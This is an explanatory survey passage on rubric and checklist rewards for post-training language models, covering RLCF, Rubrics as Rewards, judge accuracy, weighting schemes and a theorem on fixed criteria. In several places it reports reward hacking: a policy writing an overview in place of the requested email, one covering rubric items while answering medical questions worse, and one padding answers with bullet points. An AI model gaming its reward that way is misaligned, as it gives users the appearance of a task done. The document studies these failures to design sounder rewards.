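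Another example shows why it helps to discard close pairs. The prompt asks for a sentence containing the word "dense", and both responses are good sentences about a forest. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, about the same gap as between the translation and the jumble. Using the checklist, the judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6, so RLCF would probably have dropped the pair. Training on Skywork's choice would have taught the policy an arbitrary preference. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often Skywork does this.

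### Why one question had to be universal

Every checklist also included the same question, whatever the instruction. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response the user wanted instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues took this as a sign of reward hacking, so they added this question and gave it the maximum weight of 100. It asks whether the response addresses the request directly, without off-topic material, and whether its tone suits the context.

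An overview can do well on a checklist because each question is about a single property, and a description of an email can share many properties with the email. For example, an invented reply to the landlord prompt might read, "The email will mention the report of 3 March and ask for repair by Friday." It is under 150 words, it gives the date, and a lenient judge might accept that it asks for the repair. Only the question "Is it an email to the landlord?" clearly rules it out, and a model writing 130,000 checklists won't always include such an obvious question.

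The remedy was a fixed rubric with one item. A general standard was still needed alongside the criteria tailored to each instruction, because some requirements apply to every response and are easy to overlook when writing criteria for a single one. *QUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar mixture, weighting general criteria at 0.3 and prompt-specific criteria at 0.7. Viswanathan and colleagues do not report how often the overviews appeared or how much the added item reduced them. Checklist rewards can still fail in this way. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics covered more of the rubric items but did worse on physicians' criteria.

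### What training on checklists achieved

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on preference labels from five sources. Two were reward models that output only a number, Skywork and ArmoRM. The other three used the 72-billion-parameter judge, one with the checklists, one with UltraFeedback's four fixed aspects, and one with only a general prompt.

FollowBench adds constraints to its prompts over five levels, and the table shows how often responses met every constraint. IFEval uses programs to check requirements such as format. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which test general conversation, a judge compares the responses with those of a version of GPT-4. All figures are percentages.

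| Source of labels | FollowBench | InFoBench | IFEval, lenient | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 75.0 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 75.8 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 73.8 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge, four fixed aspects | 72.6 | 80.0 | 71.5 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 73.0 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| RLCF | 75.3 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

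RLCF was the only method that improved the starting model on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, the gain was largest on the prompts with the most constraints. Scores rose from 54.4% to 61.8% at the hardest level, compared with 87.4% to 88.6% at the easiest. One would expect this if checklists mainly stop a judge from overlooking requirements.

The best evidence for the checklists is the comparison with a run that used the same judge without them. RLCF scored 5 points higher on FollowBench and 8 points higher on InFoBench. Access to a larger model can't explain these gains, since both runs had it. Simply imitating the larger model's answers lowered the policy's scores to 73.5% on InFoBench and 32.6% on Arena-Hard.

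But RLCF also had the checking programs and many more judgments. With six questions, the judge gives each response 150 scores instead of 25. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) argues that splitting a verdict into items can make a reward less noisy, and that checklists should help most where overall verdicts are noisy. Some of RLCF's advantage could therefore come from averaging more scores, whatever the questions were. Averaging can't explain the Spanish example, where the judge without a checklist gave the jumble 100 every time, so there was no noise to average out. A run with the same number of general questions would show how much the specific content matters.

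The comparison with the four fixed aspects comes closer to testing prompt-specific criteria against fixed ones. RLCF won on all five benchmarks in the table, by about 4 points on InFoBench and nearly 6 on IFEval. Its lead on FollowBench is probably wider than it looks, because the fixed-aspect judge's score of 72.6 appears to be a mistake. The scores for the five levels average 70.1, and three of them are identical to those for the judge without a checklist, so one of the rows may contain a copying error. The fixed-aspect judge also used a coarser 1-to-5 scale and had no programs. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length, it beat RLCF, 38.7% to 37.1%.

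Skywork did better than RLCF on both tests of general conversation, and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. ArmoRM nearly matched RLCF on InFoBench, so the gain there isn't specific to checklists. RLCF raised the starting model's strict IFEval score only from 72.5% to 72.6%, and Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that IFEval results vary somewhat from run to run. The title of their paper is too strong for these results. Checklists were better than the two reward models for teaching this policy to follow constraints, but not for improving its scores on general conversation.

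### Which parts of the method mattered

Checklists written from responses trained a better policy than those written directly from the instruction. On IFEval's lenient count, the response-based checklists raised the policy's score to 77.3%, while the direct ones left it slightly below its starting point, at 74.3%. Response-based checklists also did better on FollowBench, with 75.3% against 72.8%, but the two were about even on InFoBench, with 84.1% and 84.3%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the starting model had already learned to follow instructions, so it had less to learn from a checklist that only restated them. These results support looking at responses first more strongly than the checklist ratings did, but they don't show whether the improvement came from better coverage or clearer questions.

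On FollowBench, the policy scored 75.3% with both the judge and the programs, 73.8% with the judge alone and 73.6% with the programs alone. RLCF also raised the score on content constraints, such as a request to take inflation into account when discussing interest rates, from 60.0% to 66.4%. Viswanathan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that checklists make the policy attend to the whole instruction.

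There are two reasons to doubt that result. Without the programs, the content score was 55.2%, so adding them seems to have raised it by 11 points, even though they are supposed to check only syntax and format and can't check whether an answer considered inflation. The published content scores also differ by multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests the test used 125 prompts. If so, the rise from 60.0% to 66.4% would be eight more successful responses.

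RLCF was also less successful with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. At this stage, neither RLCF nor ordinary supervised training on WildChat conversations was clearly better. Supervised training raised the model's FollowBench score from 38.8% to 55.8%, while RLCF raised it to 51.7%. Dropping the programs helped this time, bringing RLCF to 55.3%. But supervised training lowered the model's Arena-Hard score from 19.6% to 8.8%, while RLCF left it almost unchanged at 19.4%.

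The method also needs a lot of computing time. Grading took about four days on eight H100 data-centre graphics processors, compared with about three hours for training the policy. Asking for five scores per question instead of 25 cut the grading time from 92 hours to 40. The resulting policy did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but its gains on FollowBench were less consistent, and it got worse at constraints on content and situation. Averaging many scores may matter most for requirements that are hard to judge.

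### Why a less accurate scorer can train a better policy

Viswanathan and colleagues also tested the checklist scores on RewardBench, where they did much worse than the specialised reward models on safety and reasoning.

| Scorer | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Checklists | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

The scorer with the lowest accuracy on safety and reasoning produced the policy that followed instructions best. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier reports that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to its value in training, but they don't explain the pattern in their own results. Much of it makes sense given what each test rewards.

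On many safety prompts, the better response is a refusal. A checklist written from a harmful request will tend to check whether the response did what the user wanted, so it favours compliance, as would the universal question about addressing the request directly. This bias lowers the score on RewardBench but has little effect on FollowBench, which tests whether a model does as the user asks. The bias would still matter in a real product. Viswanathan and colleagues say that RLCF isn't a substitute for safety training, and none of their five benchmarks tests whether the trained policy became less safe.

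For reasoning problems, a checklist question such as "Is the final answer correct?" covers the main requirement but doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problem. Prometheus had the same trouble with the C++ program that counted every word in a file. Most WildChat instructions probably contain requirements that are easier to check than a proof, so a judge that is weak at reasoning can still label them usefully.

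The two experiments also used different checklists. For RewardBench, the researchers wrote them without looking at any responses, and training with checklists of that kind had produced a weaker policy. The scores in the table may therefore understate the accuracy of the checklists that RLCF used.

RLCF and RewardBench also use different pairs. DPO needs a ranking of two responses from the same policy, which are often similar, and RLCF discards pairs it rates as too close. RewardBench counts every pair. A scorer could rank 95 of 100 pairs correctly but prefer the wrong reply in the five where one leaves out a deadline. A policy trained on its labels would then learn to leave deadlines out.

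Skywork's accuracy was still useful, since Skywork trained the best policy on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. On both, a judge picks the response it prefers, and RewardBench's labels similarly record which response was preferred. The mismatch appears when a benchmark of general preference is used to predict how well a policy will follow detailed instructions. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had found a similar mismatch, but in RLCF it is fairly clear what the benchmark failed to measure.

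### Repetitions and successors

The NeurIPS version of the paper also tests two other chat models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct. Both improved even though they were trained on responses they hadn't written, so the benefit isn't confined to Qwen. These results come from the same research group.

Zhou and Tan independently tested the checklists, but not the training. They took 100 pairs from RewardBench, had GPT-5 mini write the checklists, and had GPT-5 apply them. With TICK's direct method, the preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. With checklists written from sampled responses, as in RLCF, the figures were 70, 16 and 14. In a second test, on authors' replies to peer reviews, the direct method again did slightly better. The samples are too small to show that the direct method is better, but the earlier advantage of looking at responses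 first did not reappear. Seeing responses may matter less with a stronger model, which can anticipate common failures without them. Checklists don't reliably help judges in general. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) found less consistent benefits when judges scored single responses than when they compared two.

Other researchers have extended checklist rewards beyond single text replies. *CM2* (2026) applies them to models that use software tools over several turns. Its checklists come from existing records of such work, so the writer can see which steps the task involved. Producing them costs about $0.10 per record. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a yes/no checklist for each image prompt alongside a reward learned from preferences. Combining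 them makes sense given the original results, in which checklists were better for constraints and Skywork for general appeal. The image judge can also answer "irrelevant", so an image isn't penalised for a question that doesn't apply to it.

RLCF fixed the weight of each checklist item when it generated the checklist. According to *I2C-GRPO* (2026), DIVA weights each item by how much its scores vary across a group of responses, so an item that every response satisfies has no influence. RLCF also collected its pairs once, before training, whereas several newer methods, including QUBRIC, use GRPO and score new responses throughout training.

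Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, object that RLCF only prompts its checklist writer and judge, so neither learns from the preferences it is supposed to capture. Their system, Rubric-ARM, trains both and beat earlier rubric-based reward models and reasoning judges, with an average gain of 4.7% on reward-modelling benchmarks. Policies trained on its judgments also improved.

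## Checking each criterion and turning the verdicts into one reward

RLCF used its weighted scores only to decide which of two responses to label "chosen". In GRPO the score is the reward, so how a developer combines the verdicts affects training directly. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained policies with GRPO on prompt-specific rubrics for medicine and science. It compared a fixed weighted sum with a judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one score.

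### A fixed sum or one overall score

The researchers started with about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions, each with a reference answer. Given that answer, GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones. The researchers asked for 7 to 20 items per question and got about 7.5 on average, so most lists were near the minimum length. Each item is essential, important, optional or a "pitfall", meaning a mistake to avoid.

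In one published example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. The table shortens the rubric and adds the weight that Gunjal and colleagues gave each kind of item.

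| Item | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | optional | 0.3 |
| Doesn't overlook the risk of overcorrection | pitfall | 0.9 |

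In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a yes/no verdict on each item, and the reward is a weighted average, as in RLCF. With yes/no verdicts, this is the weight of the items passed divided by the total weight. Suppose a response does the arithmetic correctly but makes the dangerous recommendation to give all 780 mEq at once. If it passes the items on the formula, the calculation and the patient's data, it scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 5.3 = 0.45. Gunjal and colleagues defined an essential item as one whose absence makes the response invalid, but a response that fails one loses only that item's weight.

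Pitfalls also need careful wording. The original item in this example begins "Does not mention the risks", so a response that ignores the risks meets it. The negative weight GPT-4o assigned would penalize that response, but a weight of +0.9 would reward it. Gunjal and colleagues explain that they phrase pitfalls positively, as things the response avoids. Any item that kept its original wording would have had the same problem.

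In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1:

r = f(prompt, response, rubric)

Nobody sets numerical weights here. The judge decides how much each failure matters.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged them. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies on the judge's rating without a rubric, on its rating when it could see the reference answer, and on four equally weighted general criteria (correct, complete, concise and useful). They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria, which 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to write (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). They tested the science policies on GPQA-Diamond,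 a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues report gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over the judge without a rubric. Both are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26 points would count as 30%. The four general criteria did worse than the prompt-specific ones, which the researchers say is because the general criteria miss requirements and common errors. GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain could come from policies learning what this judge accepts. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem because its answers are fixed.

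A second experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and another 1,000 for testing. All three rubric rows below use implicit aggregation.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
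| Judge with physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the judge with a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. Showing the judge a reference answer adds 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric adds another 4.2. As with Prometheus, much of the benefit comes from giving the judge a good answer. Across four judges, adding rubrics improved the trained policy by 0.1 to 4.7 points, with the largest gain for the smallest judge.

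The judge's overall score may have worked better than the sum because the sum relies on fixed weights, which Gunjal and colleagues call "brittle". They found that removing the importance labels did no harm, so the judge can apparently infer which items matter without them. But nobody can see what priorities it applied.

### How often a single verdict is right

The accuracy of a summed reward depends on the accuracy of the individual verdicts. If a judge is right about each of five items 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right 59% of the time. Benchmarks such as RewardBench can't detect these errors.

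*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 single verdicts. The researchers took instructions and human-written or human-checked criteria from existing benchmarks and collected ordinary model responses to the instructions. Four judges first marked whole checklists, and the researchers kept only the items on which the judges disagreed. The same judges then marked those items one at a time, and the 2,034 on which they now agreed became the easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments about the remaining items, and the 1,452 on which both reached the same verdict became the hard set.

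Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%. Qwen2.5-7B, the kind of small open model that researchers often use to save money, scored 65.2% on the easy set.

These figures understate how well judges do on ordinary criteria, because the researchers discarded every item that the four judges found uncontroversial. The labels are also imperfect. Human annotators agreed with 85% of a sample of 160. o3 also helped write the labels for the hard set, so its first place there is suspect.

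Accuracy also depends on what the criterion is about. The table gives a selection of the 13 types, in percent.

| Type of criterion | Qwen3 235B | gpt-oss 120B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required content | 77.1 | 86.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 |
| Limits on quantity | 78.6 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 88.6 |
| Required order | 80.0 | 94.7 | 61.3 | 89.3 |
| Quality | 74.8 | 83.2 | 72.5 | 75.2 |
| Completing the task | 73.5 | 86.6 | 66.3 | 72.4 |
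| Style and tone | 79.4 | 87.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Keeping to a role | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 77.6 |
| All 13 types | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |

Three of the four judges scored below their own averages on criteria about quality and keeping to a role, where it is often unclear what counts as a pass. GPT-4o did worst on required order, which is much less subjective. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge will check concrete criteria reliably, and would do better to test the judge on each type of criterion or, as RLCF did, check the simplest requirements with a program.

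Judges were more accurate when they marked one item at a time. With written reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% this way and 70.4% when it marked the whole checklist at once. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the benchmark includes only items on which whole-checklist marking had produced disagreement, and many of its labels come from agreement in one-at-a-time marking. The gap is still wide, and it makes the success of implicit aggregation more puzzling, since that method also shows the judge the whole rubric. One possible explanation is that a judge giving an overall score can discount an item it has misread, while a sum counts every wrong verdict in full.

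*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents an open-source toolkit for this kind of marking, reports similar disagreement on criteria that AI researchers wrote for research reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but only 14–15% of those about listing things or going into depth. On chemistry exams marked by people, Gemini 3 Flash matched 78.0% of the human verdicts, and 80.7% after seeing five marked examples.

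A more worrying possibility is that judges react to the criterion without properly checking the response. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B mark model responses against HealthBench's criteria and a set of criteria for research tasks. They then trained a small classifier to predict the verdicts from the criterion's wording alone. The classifier beat chance on both sets, scoring above 0.5 and sometimes above 0.8 after correction for the imbalance between passes and fails.

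Even a perfect judge could produce that result, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. For example, more responses would pass "recommends seeing a doctor" than "gives the correct starting dose". Bagaria and colleagues recognise that differences in difficulty could explain their result, so they ran two further tests.

In the first test, another model wrote one response that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge correctly passed one and failed the other in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second test, the response stayed the same and the model reversed the criterion's meaning. The judge changed its verdict for 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's. Tossing a coin for each verdict would have changed it half the time, so the judge largely ignored the reversal.

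A 7-billion-parameter model produced the rewritten responses and criteria, so some were probably faulty. The judge was the small Qwen model that scored 65.2% on RubricEval's easy set. The reversal tests are good evidence against using that model to supply a reward, but they provide little evidence about stronger judges.

### The landlord email in numbers

Even correct verdicts can add up to the wrong choice. Suppose Sam needs the heating working by Friday because a friend is bringing a newborn baby to stay, so an email without the deadline is useless. Here are two new replies.

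> **Reply C.** Dear Ms Hale, I reported on 3 March that my heating was broken, and it still isn't working. I'd be grateful if you could look into it when you have a moment. Kind regards, Sam

> **Reply D.** The heating in my flat is still broken. Get it fixed by Friday.

With the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*, a judge that made no mistakes would mark them like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply C | Reply D |
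|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for repair by Friday | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Gives 3 March as the date of the report | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Is under 150 words | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Is polite | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Has a greeting and a signature | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

C wins by 0.67 to 0.57, although it leaves out the deadline, the one thing Sam must have. The deadline has the largest weight, but the date, politeness and greeting together outweigh it.

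One remedy is a gate, which multiplies the sum by 0 if the response misses an essential item and by 1 otherwise. Another is to raise the deadline's weight. D overtakes C once that weight exceeds 1.3. Above 2.0, the combined weight of the other four items, no reply that omits the deadline can outscore one that includes it.

| Rule | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 0.40 |
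| Original weights | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Deadline's weight raised to 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Original weights with a gate on the deadline | 0 | 0.57 |

A penalty can have the same effect as a gate. Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit allows negative weights, divides the total by the sum of the positive weights, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A penalty of 2.0 for leaving out the deadline would give C a score of (2.0 − 2.0) / 3.0 = 0.

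Gates are risky when verdicts are unreliable. If the judge wrongly fails the deadline item one time in ten, one perfect email in ten scores zero, whereas under the original sum it would lose a third of its marks. A gate can also leave a weak policy with nothing to learn from. If only 5% of its responses include the deadline, about 44% of groups of 16 contain no such response. Every score in those groups is zero, so GRPO has no above-average response to reinforce. Giving the deadline item a large weight instead avoids this, because the responses can still differ in score on the other items.

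### Choosing weights and making them count

Someone still has to decide that the deadline matters most. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026; not the group behind *Rubrics on Trial*) argue that language models assign numerical weights unreliably and should compare criteria two at a time instead. They ask a model which of two criteria matters more for the prompt, then ask again with the order reversed. If the answers agree, they weight the chosen criterion above the other by a fixed ratio, such as 3 to 1. Otherwise they weight the two equally.

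These ratios form a table with a row and a column for each criterion. The method takes the weights from the table's principal eigenvector. If the comparisons are consistent, the ratios between the weights match them exactly. If not, the weights are a compromise. When the comparisons contradict each other too much, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the model reassesses them. Five criteria need 20 comparisons per round, but the same weights are used for every response to the prompt. The method beat equal weights and other weighting methods on six sets of preferences, and produced better policies.

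Suppose that, for the landlord email, the model judges the deadline more important than every other item, and the others equally important. With a ratio of 2, the deadline gets two of six shares and C still wins, by 4/6 to 3/6. With a ratio of 3 the replies tie, and with a ratio of 4 D wins. The comparisons show only that the deadline matters more. How much more depends on a setting that the researchers choose for all prompts.

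Overlapping criteria are also a problem. In one of the paper's examples, a poor response wins under equal weights because three similar items all reward the same recommendation. Comparing two of these items should produce a tie, so their weights stay equal. The recommendation therefore still counts three times unless the model also rates those items as less important than the rest.

Even well-chosen weights may not have the intended effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give a continuous score, based on how much more probability the model assigns to "yes" than to "no". It defines a criterion's gain as its average score among responses that meet it minus its average among those that don't. For example, including a greeting might have a gain of 20 because greetings are easy to see, while setting a deadline might have a gain of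 5 because people phrase deadlines in many ways. With equal weights, the greeting would then have four times as much influence on the reward as the deadline.

Fan and colleagues split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

difference in reward = base signal + gain imbalance + residual

The base signal depends on how many more criteria one response meets than the other. The imbalance term is positive if the better response happens to meet the high-gain criteria, and the residual is the remaining noise in the judge's scores. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response, but only 86.44% when it favoured the worse one.

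Rescaling every criterion to the same gain lowered the share of groups with every response in the right order from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the rescaling used the true labels. When a criterion has a small gain, dividing by it also magnifies the noise in its scores. Plain yes/no verdicts did even worse, at 31.4%, partly because they produced many ties.

The paper's solution is to limit extreme scores. For each group of responses, the method finds a typical low score and a typical high score, and moves any score outside that range to the nearer of the two. This raised the share of perfectly ordered groups to 77.2%. The effect on training was larger. On WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, Mistral-7B scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores and 52.2 after training on the limited ones, averaged over three runs. Both versions used the same judge, criteria and weights.

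Fan and colleagues also found that the benchmark's official importance weights were often no better than equal ones, lowering the share of perfectly ordered groups in four of ten set-ups and leaving it unchanged in two. But they defined the right order by counting the criteria each response meets, which ranks C above D by four to two. That count treats every criterion as equally important, so the test can't show whether importance weights are useful.

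### Weighting criteria by how well they separate responses

Some criteria tell a developer little about which response is better. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group. Their method borrows from exam design, where item response theory estimates a student's ability from which questions the student got right, allowing for the differences between questions. Here the "student" is a response and the "questions" are the criteria:

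P(response i meets criterion j) = Φ(aⱼ(zᵢ − bⱼ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and zᵢ is the response's quality. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The discrimination aⱼ is how sharply that chance rises with quality. For a criterion with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, a response of quality 0 passes 16% of the time and one of quality 2 passes 84% of the time. If the discrimination is 2, these figures become 2% and 98%, so we learn much more about the response from the verdict.

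A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the wording of the prompt and the criterion, which is possible for much the same reason that Bagaria and colleagues' classifier worked. The reward is the quality level that best fits the response's whole pattern of passes and fails, assuming that extreme levels are rare. Two responses with the same weighted sum can therefore get different rewards. The network keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy improves, so a criterion that has become easy can lose influence.

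Policies trained from Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria with this reward than with a weighted sum, averaged over four datasets. For two other starting models, the differences were only −0.2 and +0.1 points. DIVA's variance-based weights led to a slightly lower weighted score than the plain sum (73.1% against 73.8%). Yazdani and colleagues trained each policy only once, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

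The clearer benefit is speed. Once the method has estimates for each criterion, it can have the judge check only those that will reveal most about the current responses. With half the criteria, it came within 0.1 points of a weighted sum that used all of them. On the medical and science data, this roughly halved the judging time and cut the time for a whole training step by 24–29%.

Yazdani and colleagues point out that a criterion can separate responses well without mattering to the user. Politeness gets a high discrimination if polite emails also tend to meet most of the other criteria, while the deadline gets a low one if it appears in good and bad emails alike, and C may then beat D again. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality, and its developers suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need several qualities.

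### When the rubric doesn't settle the winner

None of these methods can recover a priority that nobody has stated. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge picks a winner that the rubric doesn't determine and doesn't declare the extra assumption it needed. In the paper's example, two answers to "How can I get to campus?" each meet two of four criteria. The first gives two options with costs, and the second recommends a single option in a few words. The rubric permits one set of weights that favours the first answer by 0.70 to 0.30 and another that favours the second by the same margin.

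Their test computes the difference between the two responses' scores under every set of weights the rubric allows. If the same response wins every time, the rubric supports that verdict. If the winner changes, the rubric supports neither response, and a judge should either report this or state the priority it is adding.

Pan, Xia and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether judges follow such a rule when given one. They told six open models, with reasoning switched off, which response was better on each of five criteria, so the models had no text to misread. The prompt required a verdict of "underdetermined" whenever the criteria conflicted, meaning each response was better on at least one, and it banned majority voting and invented weights. All six models were right on every control case, where one response was at least as good on everything or the two were equal. But they picked a winner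 in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. When the researchers swapped the two responses, 577 choices stayed with the same response, and all of them followed the banned majority vote.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in this artificial setting, leaving 2 violations in 9,720 judgments. It helped less when the judge had to read the responses and the rubric left the trade-off open. Pan, Xia and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 such conflicts. Even with an explicit rule, the same model still named a winner in 16 of 45 usable trials on real responses where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted.

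A verdict that the rubric does support can also be wrong for a particular person. The researchers applied a rule to a set of human ratings under which a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time when it used that rater's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average of other raters' scores. A policy trained on one judge's verdicts may therefore suit some users badly even if nobody disputes the rubric.

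Leaving pairs that the rubric doesn't decide out of training is an obvious precaution, and it is easy with DPO. GRPO needs a number for every response, so it ranks even the responses that the rubric doesn't decide between. If that number is an explicit sum, a developer can inspect and change the priorities behind it. With implicit aggregation, the more successful method in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge may apply different priorities to each prompt and leave no record of them.

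The landlord rubric has this problem if we remove its weights. Its five criteria cover everything Sam asked for, and a judge could mark both replies correctly on each one, yet C wins under some weightings and D under others. The rubric needs to state that the deadline matters more than everything else combined. D then wins under every weighting consistent with that statement. With a sixth or seventh criterion instead, the judge still wouldn't know that the baby arrives on Saturday.

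## The argument that fixed criteria miss what a task requires

Anyone who knows about the baby can fix the landlord rubric by giving the deadline enough weight. A developer who uses one list for every prompt can't, because a weight that suits Sam's email would be wrong for a poem. Two groups of researchers have built judges based on this objection. One group also offers a mathematical proof that fixed criteria must fail, but the proof establishes much less than later writers have concluded from it.

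### An essay and a maths problem

Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, contrast marking an essay with marking a maths answer. A judge marking an essay has to weigh qualities such as relevance and clarity, some of which are matters of taste, while a judge marking a maths answer has to check every step. These are different procedures, so adding criteria to a checklist may not help. A judge given the criteria "correct", "clear" and "complete" could pass a fluent proof on all three and miss a mistake in line four, because none of the criteria requires it to rework that line. Saha and colleagues add that developers can't realistically write separate instructions by hand for every kind of task people bring to a chatbot.

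In *CARMO*, Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) are more concerned with reward hacking. In their example, a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. The policy has learned to write lists because preferred answers in the training data often contained bullet points, so it gives the student a tidy outline with little analysis. They also argue that a criterion that helps with one task can harm another, as when a rubric for factual consistency is applied to a story.

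The Napoleon example is weaker evidence against written criteria than it seems, because the reward model learned to favor bullet points from preference data, not from a rubric. A fixed criterion such as "depth of analysis" would lower the outline's score if the judge applied it properly. Saha and colleagues' contrast is harder to rebut because it concerns what the judge has to do as well as what it should value.

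### A theorem about finite lists

Gupta and colleagues' Theorem 2 puts the objection in mathematical form. Each criterion is a function that assigns a number to any pair of prompt and response. The true reward R, meaning how good the response really is, is another such function. The reward model is a weighted sum of n criteria plus a constant:

R̂ = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ + β

Prompts and responses come from some probability distribution, so each function has an average and a variance, and any two have a covariance. Gupta and colleagues prove that for any finite set of criteria there is some true reward that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of them. The proof treats functions like arrows in space:

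1. Subtract each criterion's average from it. This leaves all the covariances unchanged.
2. For functions that average zero, let the average of X × Y play the part of the dot product. This is their covariance, so two functions are perpendicular when they are uncorrelated.
3. The weighted sums of the n centred criteria fill a subspace of at most n dimensions, just as the weighted sums of two arrows fill at most a plane.
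4. The space of all such functions has more than n dimensions, so some function lies outside the subspace. Subtract its projection onto the subspace. The remainder isn't zero, and it is perpendicular to every criterion. Take this remainder, plus any constant, as R.

Because R and R̂ are uncorrelated, the mean squared error has no cross term:

E[(R − R̂)²] = Var(R) + Var(R̂) + (E[R] − E[R̂])²

The last two terms can't be negative, so the best possible rubric makes both zero by giving every response the same score, the average of R. Step 4 requires enough dimensions. A world with only a few possible prompts and responses might not have enough, but language has plenty.

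A criterion can be useful within each task and still have no correlation with quality across tasks. Suppose that showing one's working makes a maths answer good and an essay bad, and that leaving it out does the reverse. If these four cases are equally likely, half of the responses that show working are good, and so are half of those that don't.

| Task | Shows working (c) | Quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
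| Maths | 1 | 1 |
| Maths | 0 | 0 |
| Essay | 1 | 0 |
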